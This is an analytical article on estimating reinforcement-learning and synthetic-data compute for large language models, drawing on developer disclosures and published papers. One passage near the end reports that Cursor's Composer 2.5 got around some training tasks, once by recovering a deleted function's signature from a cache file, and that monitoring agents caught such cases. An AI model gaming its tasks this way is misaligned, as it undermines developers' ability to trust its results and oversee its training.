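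Developers can reduce the waiting by generating and training at the same time on separate chips. Reflection AI did this because its rollouts varied so much in length: the median took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five used a rollout that had taken more than six hours. It used 3.9 to 5.4 chips for generation for every training chip. *TAILROLL* (2026) points out that separate chips don't remove all the idle time. In Olmo 3's RL, the training chips spent 75 percent of their time waiting for rollouts, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about five times as much chip time as training. Generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP at 8N, so if every rollout was used in an update, a chip-hour of generation performed about a fifteenth as much arithmetic as a chip-hour of training.

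Other systems show the same imbalance. *TAILROLL* reports that generation takes 50 to 76 percent of step time, with the share rising with response length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 to 91 percent with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95 percent with limits of 32,000 or more. Both papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their baselines may be slower than the best current systems, but these shares are far above the 20 or 25 percent of FLOP that generation accounts for.

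These shares allow a rough estimate of utilisation for the whole run. Suppose that the update and the reference pass, which make up 80 percent of the FLOP at 10N, run at 40 percent utilisation. If generation takes 75 percent of the time, they take the remaining 25 percent. Overall utilisation is then 0.25 × 40 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 percent, about a third of a typical pretraining figure.

The example's RL run uses 1.8 percent as many FLOP as pretraining, but at exactly a third of pretraining's utilisation it takes 5.3 percent as many chip-hours. On H100s, pretraining at 40 percent utilisation would take about 2 million chip-hours and RL about 108,000. If generation instead took 95 percent of the time, the same calculation would give RL an overall utilisation of 2.5 percent. RL would then need about 575,000 chip-hours for the same FLOP, or 28 percent as many as pretraining.

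Long contexts may slow the update as well. Reflection AI reports 21 percent utilisation in steady pretraining, but 13.7 percent when it trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent at 512,000. Part of the decline comes from the way it calculates utilisation, which doesn't count the attention operations. Reflection AI publishes no comparable figure for RL, so outsiders have to assume one to convert its RL chip-hours to FLOP.

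### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake is to count only the tokens the model trained on. *Divergent Paths* (2026) measures an RL run that dropped every group of responses with identical scores. Generation, including reading prompts and other input, accounted for 89 percent of the FLOP, so an estimate of 6N FLOP per trained token would have counted only 11 percent.

A milder version applies the pretraining factor of 6 to all rollout tokens and leaves out generation. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) does this in studying how RL results improve with compute. The omission makes little difference when comparing similar runs within the study, but the figures are a quarter lower than they would be at 8N. Adding them to another developer's RL compute gives a consistent total only if both are calculated on the same basis.

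Token counts can also be wrong when an analyst uses published settings without checking what they describe. A run can reuse prompts, so it may process many more than the prompt collection contains. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, the collection held 28,570 prompts, but the model trained for 6,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, for a total of 192,000, nearly seven times the size of the collection. The maximum rollout length is also an unreliable substitute for the mean. Olmo 3's limit was 32,000 tokens, but its rollouts averaged 14,628, so using the limit would more than double the estimate.

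Reported utilisation needs similar care because it often covers only the update. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates FLOP from the utilisation that verl, an open-source RL system, records during training. Its developers state that the result excludes generation and the reference pass, which together make up 4N of the 10N. The utilisation figure in *ThunderSync* (2026) includes the time training chips spend waiting but excludes the chips that generate rollouts and their FLOP.

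Applying the training chips' utilisation to a whole cluster can greatly overstate the total compute. Suppose that five chips generate rollouts for every chip that trains, and that the training chips run at 30 percent utilisation and the rollout chips at 2 percent. The average across the cluster is about 7 percent, so an analyst who assumed 30 percent for every chip would get more than four times the true FLOP.

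The last mistake is to compare a share of FLOP with a share of chip-hours or money. The extra RL for Olmo 3.1 took 12 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining, but if it ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation, it would have used only 4 percent as many FLOP. A developer that reports RL as 20 percent of its training cost may have used a smaller share of its FLOP on RL than one that reports 10 percent of FLOP. An analyst has to convert both figures to the same unit before comparing them, and the result depends heavily on the utilisation assumed for RL.

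## What developers report about reinforcement-learning compute

Few developers have published anything about how much compute their RL used, and most of those gave a ratio or percentage without naming the unit. Their statements are still the best available evidence of how large r has become, and several can be checked with the arithmetic above.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025 and published its training cost that September, in the supplement to an article in *Nature*. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, its experimental predecessor, used about 101,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips. Creating fine-tuning data used another 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 used 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000. Both models started from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining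 used 2,664,000 GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so the later work added about 5.5 percent to that compute.

Given those hours, an earlier outside estimate seems too high. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* summarises an analysis in which Epoch AI put R1's training at about 6e23 FLOP and $1 million. An H800 has the same 16-bit peak as an H100, so 147,000 hours at full speed would yield only 5.2e23 FLOP. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, but reaching 6e23 FLOP would still have required nearly 60 percent utilisation. At the 12.5 percent of 16-bit peak calculated above for an RL run, the total would be 6.5e22 FLOP, or 2 percent of V3's pretraining compute. Epoch AI put R1-Zero's RL at about a fifth of pretraining compute, so that figure is probably several times too high as well.

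When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said only that it had trained the model with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI takes this to mean the RL stage alone. The ratio is hard to use because OpenAI has not published the amount for o1. Suppose both models share a base model. If o1's RL took 10 percent as much compute as pretraining that base, o3's RL would take as much as pretraining. If o1's RL took 1 percent, o3's would take only 10 percent.

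Other models from the same months used much less compute. The Decoder reports about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 1e23 FLOP, for the reasoning stage of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and under 1e20 FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both relied heavily on synthetic data from other models, so their own training accounted for only part of the compute behind their reasoning ability.

In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that RL for its open-weight model M1 had taken three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, or 1.1e23 FLOP at 12.5 percent utilisation. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, and MiniMax had just continued its base model's pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1e24 FLOP by the usual formula. RL would then have used less than 6 percent as much compute as that stage, and a smaller percentage relative to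 all pretraining.

A month later, xAI made a much larger claim for Grok 4, saying it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips, to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI also said Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. "Pretraining scale" most naturally means that r was about 1, but "scale" could refer to FLOP, chip-hours or cluster size. If RL and pretraining took equal chip-hours and RL ran at a third of pretraining's utilisation, r would be about 0.33 in FLOP. xAI also reports a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training, which may have narrowed the gap in utilisation.

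Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI scaled up. Its database lists 5.0e26 FLOP for the model and labels the entry speculative. Together, the two figures imply that the chips averaged 57 percent of their peak 16-bit throughput. That is above the usual range for pretraining and far above what RL usually achieves, so if RL took half the chip time, either the estimate of hours is too low or the estimate of FLOP is too high.

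*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. If that cost is the chip-hours used to pretrain V3, on which V3.2 is built, post-training took at least 266,000 hours, nearly twice as many as R1's. If the cost is instead measured in FLOP, and the whole budget went to RL at 10N FLOP per token, the model processed at least 0.9 trillion rollout tokens.

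It is unclear whether the 10 percent budget includes the specialist models that DeepSeek trained first. DeepSeek trained these models in six domains with large-scale RL, then used them to write training data for the main model, which went through thousands of further RL steps. It matters less whether the pretraining total used for comparison includes V3.2's own continued pretraining, because those 944 billion tokens added only about 6 percent to V3's pretraining compute.

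DeepSeek also argues that developers of open models have put too little compute into post-training, which limits the models' performance on hard tasks. If so, r would tend to be higher for closed models. But DeepSeek has no access to closed developers' budgets, so the argument is an inference from how their models perform.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has disclosed the largest shares. Its models are closed, but the recent ones start from another developer's open weights. For Composer 1.5, released in early 2026, Cursor scaled up RL more than twentyfold over the first Composer, and said at the time that post-training had taken more compute than pretraining the base model. If post-training and pretraining compute for Composer 1.5 were roughly equal, RL for the first Composer would have taken about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining, close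 to the share for R1.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two kinds of training, continued pretraining on mostly code and then RL on coding tasks in simulated user sessions. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's launch post did not mention Kimi, and a developer found out from an internal model name. Cursor's Lee Robinson then said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the training compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

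With Composer 2.5, which uses the same base, the company named Kimi K2.5 from the start and gave a larger share. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". Epoch AI estimates the base at 5.8e24 FLOP. If that is the other 15 percent, the total is:

**5.8e24 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.9e25 FLOP**

This total is 6.7 times the base model's compute. Cursor's own part would be 3.3e25 FLOP, more than eleven times what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, the model from which it developed K2.5. A database that listed only the base model's compute for Composer 2.5 would understate the total by 85 percent.

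Cursor does not name its unit of compute, but it is probably FLOP. Its chart divides the compute into Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training, and BestHub reads the shares as 7.5, 7.5 and 85 percent in *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0e24 FLOP. Subtracting this from Epoch AI's figure leaves 2.8e24 FLOP for the joint training on text and images that *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes. The two amounts are nearly equal, as in the chart, so Cursor probably also calculated the base model's share from parameters and tokens.

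Cursor may have calculated its own share differently, however, by converting its chip-hours to FLOP at a utilisation typical of pretraining. If its training actually ran at a third of that utilisation, its share would fall to 1.1e25 FLOP and the total to 1.7e25 FLOP, or 2.9 times the base model's compute.

The higher figure implies a large but possible amount of RL. At 10N per token, 3.3e25 FLOP would cover about 100 trillion rollout tokens. Cursor describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, the run would need around 500 million rollouts, several times the 100 million that Reflection AI reported for Beam. Attention over such long contexts would use some of the compute, which would reduce the number of rollouts. On H100s at 12.5 percent utilisation, the work would take about 74 million chip-hours. Cursor trained Composer 2 partly on NVIDIA's newer B300s in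 an 8-bit format, which could reduce the chip-hours severalfold.

Another problem is that the 85 percent includes continued pretraining, which Cursor confirms it did for Composer 2.5. Continued pretraining belongs in the denominator of r, along with the original pretraining. Cursor does not say what share of its compute went to it, but the number of tokens required limits how large that share could be.

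| Continued pretraining as a share of Cursor's compute | Tokens required | r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 17 trillion | 3.3 |
| 25% | 43 trillion | 1.8 |
| 50% | 86 trillion | 0.7 |

Even at a 10 percent share, the stage that specialises the finished model in code would need more tokens than Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, so a share much above 10 percent is unlikely. If the 3.9e25 total is right, r is probably between 3 and 6. With the lower total of 1.7e25, r would be at most 1.9.

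The base figure is also an estimate, which Epoch AI labels "likely". That is weaker than its "confident" label, which already allows for an error of a factor of three. An error in the base figure would change the total proportionally but leave r almost the same. The estimate is also so close to the result of the pretraining formula that it seems to exclude Moonshot's own post-training of K2.5, some of which may be in the weights that Cursor started from.

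The same method gives 2.3e25 FLOP for Composer 2, of which 1.7e25 was Cursor's. Cursor's own compute grew about 1.9 times from Composer 2 to 2.5, while the number of synthetic tasks grew 25 times. An outsider who estimated the growth in RL compute from the number of tasks would have overestimated it more than tenfold.

### Grok 4.5 and later models

When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the new model would take about 3.9e26 FLOP. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), Cursor's chief executive said in June that the model had 1.5 trillion parameters and had trained on more than 100,000 chips. Performing 3.9e26 FLOP would take about 114 days on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation,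 and less time on the same number of newer chips.

The model was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which Cursor calls its first with SpaceXAI and describes as built on a new pretrained base. Its developers controlled every stage of training, so they could have reported RL's share of compute for a large model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the RL problems and the agents that built them, but gives no compute figure. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) also describes the training without quantities. The developers gave Grok 4.6 a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5, used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the fine-tuning data, and then ran RL on a wide range of tasks.

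Moonshot has published one quantity for the RL behind Kimi K3, its open-weight model of July 2026: the number of sandboxes. The Kimi (2026) announcement gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and leaves the training details to a technical report. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on that report, describes RL for agents in 51 million sandboxes. The compute is hard to estimate from this number without the length of the rollouts. Suppose that each sandbox hosted one rollout and that K3 was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. At 8N per token, r would be 0.02 for rollouts of 10,000 tokens and 0.23 for rollouts of 100,000 tokens.

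### What model reports and databases leave out

Open-weight developers tend to publish some indication of the scale of their RL training, but an outsider can't convert it to FLOP without guessing at least one other number.

| Model | Published about pretraining | Published about the scale of RL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Same base as V3, plus 944 billion tokens | Post-training above 10% of pretraining cost |
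| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens | More than ten teachers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | More than ten teachers |
| Beam | 23.4 billion active parameters | More than 100 million rollouts |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion total parameters | 51 million sandboxes |

DeepSeek has become less forthcoming. The introduction to V3.2's report gives the post-training share, but the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* does not, even though RL specialists are central to the method it describes. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers architecture, licences and data but omits training compute, token counts and chip-hours, so readers cannot estimate even the pretraining compute from the card alone.

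The gaps are larger for closed models. Epoch AI's 2026 table has blank compute cells for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The closed models that do have compute figures are mostly older, and some of those figures, including 6.6e25 FLOP for GPT-5, are labelled speculative. A comparison that excludes models with blank cells therefore omits most recent closed models, and its newest closed models will be months older than its newest open ones.

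The table leaves some cells blank even when the developer has published relevant figures. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also has an empty cell, although Z.ai has reported that it has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8e24 FLOP. Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, is blank as well. An analyst may be able to fill such gaps from the developers' own releases.

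The recorded compute figures don't all measure the same thing. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 are both listed at 4.4e24 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for the 32 billion active parameters and 23 trillion tokens of the GLM-4.5 family they belong to, so the figure seems to leave out their post-training. Yet GLM-4.7 scores 144.6 on Epoch AI's capability index and GLM-4.6 scores 141.4. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be partly noise. If it is real, an obvious possible cause is GLM-4.7's three months of further post-training.

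Epoch AI's estimates for two of Moonshot's models appear to cover different stages of training. Its figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is 4.2e24 FLOP, about 40 percent more than the formula gives for pretraining its base model, Kimi K2, so it apparently includes an allowance for later training. The figure for Kimi K2.5, 5.8e24 FLOP, seems to cover pretraining alone, as the Composer calculation showed. Comparing the two figures gives growth of 1.4 times, although pretraining compute roughly doubled.

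The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores large developers on what they publish, shows similar reticence more widely. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the 2025 edition, and training compute was among the subjects the companies were least open about. xAI tied for the lowest score, 14, in the same year that it advertised Grok 4's RL, so a statement about compute at a launch does not show that a developer is generally open about it.

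### Why developers withhold the figures

Developers rarely explain why they withhold compute figures. OpenAI did in 2023, when it left training compute, architecture, hardware and data out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The competitive reason applies strongly to RL. By 2025 the general methods were public, but developers were still working out how much compute to put into them. A rival that knew how much RL compute had gone into a successful model could avoid some costly experiments.

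Legal thresholds give developers another reason not to publish their post-training compute. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's post-training took the same share of compute as V3.2's, including it would raise the model's total from just below the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP to at least 1.07e25. The compute used to train the specialist models might not count towards the threshold, but a developer that published the larger total could expect questions. There is no evidence that DeepSeek left the figure out for this reason.

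The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the compute and time they used for training. Developers must give these records to authorities on request but don't have to publish them, so outside analysts may never see them. Free and open-source models are exempt from the record-keeping requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

Compute is also hard to attribute when models share training work. A developer that trains ten specialists, distils them into two models and reuses the rollouts in a third has no obvious way to decide how much compute belongs to each release. Leaving the number out is easier than defending a decision about what to count. But this difficulty can't explain why so few developers publish the raw chip-hours for each stage, as DeepSeek did for R1 and the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

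Disclosure is voluntary, and a developer with an ordinary amount of RL at an ordinary cost has little reason to announce either, so the published cases are not a random sample. DeepSeek and MiniMax advertised their efficiency by giving absolute costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, while xAI and Cursor advertised the scale of their effort by giving large shares or multiples. By reporting a high percentage for its own training after the dispute over Composer 2's origins, Cursor was also answering the charge that it had repackaged a Chinese model.

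Cursor's share is also unusually high partly because it paid nothing towards pretraining Kimi K2.5, so its entire training budget went into later stages. It also focused on coding, where tests can score answers automatically and RL is comparatively easy to extend. A general-purpose developer has to pay for its own pretraining out of the same budget. There is therefore no basis for applying Composer 2.5's ratio to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

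### Whether RL's share is rising

The statements that allow a ratio come from only a few companies.

| Model | Release | Later training ÷ pretraining | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.002 | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.055 | Chip-hours |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 1, on the natural reading | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Above 0.1 | "Cost" |
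| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Above 1 | Not stated |
| Composer 2 | Early 2026 | About 3, with continued pretraining | Not stated |
| Composer 2.5 | Spring 2026 | 5.7, with continued pretraining | Probably FLOP |

Most of the apparent growth in the table, more than a thousandfold in eighteen months, comes from switching between companies. Comparisons within a company are sounder, since counting methods probably vary less within a company than between companies. DeepSeek's three models also share the same original pretraining run, and their ratio rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent and then to more than 10 percent in a year. Cursor's ratio rose across its three models. OpenAI and xAI each reported a tenfold increase in RL compute from one model to the next, and no developer has reported a decrease.

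This is good evidence that RL's share rose between late 2024 and early 2026 at the companies that reported it, and was no longer negligible. It probably rose at other leading developers too, since they were building the same kinds of reasoning models and agents. The evidence does not establish a typical level. In the second half of 2025, a developer's r could have been 0.1 or 1 and still been consistent with everything published. Whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP could account for a factor of three of that tenfold range.

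Post-training's share of compute may since have stopped rising at some companies, because pretraining has started to grow again. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarises Moonshot's view that open developers had advanced quickly on RL and on reasoning during use, but had hardly increased model size, and most models had stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot responded with a model almost three times that size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as much compute as V3's, so DeepSeek would have had to triple its post-training compute to keep the same share as V3.2.

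Cursor's move to pretraining could sharply lower the ratio r. If Grok 4.5 took 3.9e26 FLOP in total and its RL used as much compute as all of Cursor's work on Composer 2.5, r would be only about 0.09. To keep r at 5.7, RL would have needed 3.3e26 FLOP, ten times what Cursor used for Composer 2.5. The actual value could be anywhere between these, so extrapolating Cursor's percentages to its next model would be a mistake.

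### Arguments that RL growth will slow

Increasing RL compute tenfold multiplies a developer's total training compute by about 1.43 when r is 0.05, but by 5.5 when r is 1. RL compute could grow rapidly because it started from so little. Once it takes up a large part of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

In a 2025 analysis summarised by The Decoder, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, he expected it to catch up with the total training compute of leading models as soon as 2026, after which its growth would slow to about four times a year, in line with the rest of the industry. On the natural reading of xAI's statement, Grok 4 had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining by July 2025. Most other developers have published too little to test the forecast.

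A shortage of suitable tasks could slow growth sooner, because a model learns from fewer problems as it improves. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems during the run, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as it went. In one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a working codebase and asked the model to rebuild it. For Grok 4.5, groups of agents built environments that Cursor says would in some cases have taken hundreds of engineers months. Automation has eased the shortage in software, where a test suite can check the result. It is less clear that automation will do so in fields where answers are hard to score.

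Composer 2.5 found ways around some automated tasks, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor caught such cases with monitoring agents. If developers have to check more rollouts as models become more capable, part of each increase in RL compute will go to supervision.

The cost of running the model may also limit RL. Much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching a model to reason for longer, and the developer then pays for the extra tokens in every answer. Cursor and DeepSeek penalise length during RL, which keeps this cost down. DeepSeek relaxed the penalty for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental variant that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For a product with many users, a developer may prefer to put additional compute into a larger base model that needs fewer tokens per answer.

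None of these arguments implies that RL compute will fall. Fourfold annual growth would still be fast, and if pretraining grew at the same rate, r would not change. An analyst estimating a model from late 2026 should therefore not assume that the steep rise of 2025 continued, but also has no good reason to return to the 2 percent of the InstructGPT era.

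## Counting the generation of synthetic data

The pretraining and RL formulas leave out the compute used to write synthetic data, so it needs a calculation of its own.

A generator (a model that writes synthetic data) produces different material for each stage of training. For pretraining, it mostly rewrites web pages in other forms, such as tutorials or question-and-answer lists. For fine-tuning, it writes worked solutions, usually with the reasoning included. For RL, it writes tasks and builds the environments in which the model being trained attempts them.

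The generator's size strongly affects compute, and rewriting seems to need only a small generator because the source already contains the facts. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters rewrite the same web text as math problems, then trained small models on an even mix of the results and ordinary web pages. Text from the 1-billion-parameter generator gave an average benchmark score of 15.3, against 14.8 for the 27-billion one. The largest model they trained had only 6.2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold when training much larger models. To write worked solutions, however, a generator must be able to solve the problems. The K2 Team used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for its fine-tuning data, and *K2-Horizon* calls a strong teacher essential.

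### The formula

Writing text takes only forward passes, at 2 operations per active parameter per token:

**generation compute ≈ 2 × generator's active parameters × tokens generated**

If a developer reports only the tokens it kept, the result has to be divided by the share kept. Pretraining takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so the ratio between the two is:

**generation ÷ pretraining ≈ (generator size ÷ model size) × (tokens generated ÷ tokens trained on) ÷ 3**

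Suppose a generator with 30 billion active parameters writes 3 trillion tokens for the earlier hypothetical model, which has 32 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Generation takes 1.8e23 FLOP, or about 6 percent of the model's pretraining compute. If the developer discards half of what the generator writes and still needs 3 trillion tokens, the share is about 12 percent.

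Processing the prompt takes another 2 operations per generator parameter for each prompt token. This adds little for a short math problem, but it doubles the compute when the generator rewrites a web page into a text of equal length. Filtering adds 2 operations per parameter of the filtering model for each token it processes, and training the generator takes the usual 6 per parameter per token.

| Change to the example | Total FLOP | Share of pretraining |
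|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80e23 | 6.3% |
| Half of the output discarded | 3.60e23 | 12.5% |
| A source text as long as each output | 3.60e23 | 12.5% |
| A 1-billion-parameter filter reads all output | 1.86e23 | 6.5% |
| A 30-billion-parameter judge reads all output | 3.60e23 | 12.5% |
| Generator fine-tuned on 10 billion tokens | 1.82e23 | 6.3% |

Small filters and light fine-tuning can be ignored in a rough estimate. Reading and discarded text can't.

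### Text that never reaches the corpus

The share of output kept has to be measured in tokens rather than documents, because the longest attempts are the most likely to fail. The K2 Team let its generator use up to 32,000 tokens on each programming task, and 11 percent of the solutions reached that limit before finishing. The team kept about 124 million solutions, totaling 1.3 trillion tokens. If the unfinished solutions were 11 percent of all attempts, they numbered about 15 million and used roughly 0.5 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of all the tokens generated.

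Developers may also drop a generator's reasoning and keep only its final text. The K2 Team did this for its largest synthetic collection, 3.2 trillion tokens of plans, memoranda, arguments and similar documents. The dropped reasoning could have been long. In a smaller set of instruction-following data, the team kept the reasoning, which had a median length of 3,600 tokens, compared with 465 for the response.

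To produce the same collection, the generator was given eight documents from a search index for each question. Documents in the index average about 500 tokens, so it processed roughly 4,100 tokens of input for every 2,900 tokens of text it kept. Processing the input could therefore have taken more compute than writing the final text. But the team generated about 180 texts per question on average, and storing the calculations for the eight documents could have avoided most of the repeated processing. An outsider would need to know how the inference software was set up to decide which estimate to use.

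### Estimates for large open models

*K2-Horizon* gives enough detail for a rough total. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated 0.8 trillion tokens of math solutions, which takes 5.1e22 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 5.1 billion active parameters, generated most of the rest of the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Assuming it generated all of the remaining 9.2 trillion adds 9.4e22 FLOP. The total is about 1.45e23 FLOP, or 7 percent of the flagship model's pretraining compute. Qwen3-32B generated 8 percent of the tokens but accounts for 35 percent of the compute, so an estimate based on an average generator size can be far off. Including discarded reasoning, unfinished solutions and the processing of input text could roughly double the total.

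According to *K2-V2* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote about 950 billion words of questions and answers for pretraining the team's previous model. At 1.3 tokens per word, that took 1.7e22 FLOP, about an eighth as much as for K2-Horizon.

NVIDIA has published some of the largest collections of rewritten web text. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean and English model, lists 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset and names a 12-billion-parameter generator. Generating that many tokens with a model of that size would take 4.6e22 FLOP. The K2 Team got at least 4 trillion synthetic tokens from later versions of the dataset. If NVIDIA used a generator of the same size for those tokens, generating them took about 1e23 FLOP, or 1.5 percent of the compute used to pretrain Nemotron 3 Ultra.

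Rewriting is common among other large developers, though the amounts are harder to find. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on a fully synthetic training corpus, lists Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 among the recent models that rely on rewriting, but gives no quantities.

Even when the number of synthetic tokens is published, estimates of the compute used to generate them span a wide range if the generator is unknown. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. The data company DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. Pretraining took about 1.3e24 FLOP.

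| Assumed generator size | Generation FLOP for 8 trillion tokens | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.8e22 | 4% |
| 13 billion | 2.1e23 | 16% |
| 70 billion | 1.1e24 | 84% |

The low end is more likely for the rewritten web text, because DatologyAI's earlier research found diminishing returns from generators larger than about 3 billion parameters.

### Measured costs

Two research projects recorded the chip-hours for both generation and pretraining. Both pretrained small models, so a generator of ordinary size took up an unusually large share of the total chip-hours.

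Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested SYNPRO, a method for developers who have run short of human-written text. They gave each model a tenth of the text that would normally be optimal for its size. A generator of about 1 billion parameters rewrote this text, and when the model stopped improving, they trained the generator further with RL to write about what the model had not yet learned. The process took three rounds.

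| H100-hours | 400-million-parameter model | 1.1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 26 | 29 |
| Generating text | 33 | 89 |
| Pretraining | 162 | 496 |
| Data pipeline as a share of the total | 26.7% | 19.2% |

The pipeline came to 36 percent of pretraining alone for the smaller model and 24 percent for the larger one, using the same baseline as r. Training the generator took almost the same time in both cases, so it was a smaller share for the larger model. The generator was also the same size for both models, which lowered the larger model's ratio further. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, a 1-billion-parameter generator would take a much smaller share unless it wrote far more text per training token.

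The paper also gives times for each pass over the original text: 10.9 hours of synthesis and 2.7 hours of pretraining for the smaller model. These are not totals, because the generator processed the text only three times, while the model trained for the equivalent of 60 passes over it. A reader who missed this could easily conclude that generation took four times as much compute as pretraining. An analyst has to count each generated token once and each training token as often as the model trains on it.

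SYNTH, the corpus behind *It's All Training*, is an extreme case because the paper's models trained on nothing else. Its developers started from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. They used Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce examples, fine-tuned smaller generators on them, and had those generators write almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The project took 16,044 H100-hours, excluding the calls to Gemini. The final corpus accounted for 6,145 of those hours, and exploratory work for most of the rest.

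The developers convert the hours spent on the corpus to 4.4e21 FLOP by assuming 20 percent utilisation. Counting tokens gives a lower figure of 1.9e21 FLOP, or about 9 percent utilisation, if a generator with 12 billion parameters, the size of their main one, produced all 80 billion tokens. Processing the source passages would account for some of the difference.

Utilisation seems to be even lower in projects that rewrite web text. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 H100-hours. The formula gives 1.7e21 FLOP, or 3 percent of peak. For an older dataset called REWIRE, they list about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model, which works out to 4.5 percent. These percentages count only the output, so the true utilisation was roughly twice as high if the source pages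 were about as long.

As in RL, generation therefore takes a much larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP. In the earlier example, writing 3 trillion tokens at 5 percent utilisation would take about 1 million H100-hours, while pretraining at 40 percent utilisation would take about 2 million. Generation would use 6 percent as many FLOP as pretraining but 50 percent as many chip-hours. Better inference software could narrow the gap.

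### Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

The formula also applies to models that write RL tasks or build environments. The number of finished environments is a poor measure of the compute used, because an agent may read a whole code repository, write a few files and run the tests many times before an environment works. The developer can then use that environment for thousands of rollouts, which belong in the RL calculation and should not be counted again as synthetic data. The synthetic-data count does include solutions that a separate teacher writes for fine-tuning.

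*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how much data can matter when RL compute stays the same. He, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, with equal rollout tokens and update compute but different mixes of tasks, environments and repeated attempts. The two success rates differed by 14 percentage points. In separate experiments, adding environments improved results fastest, adding tasks was second, and repeating attempts at the same tasks helped least.

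These results come from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, but they give developers a reason to put more compute into building environments and less into rollouts. An analyst who counted only the RL run would then record less compute for a model of the same ability. Few developers publish how many tokens their environment-building agents used, so this part of r is probably the hardest to estimate.

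### Sharing the cost of a reused corpus
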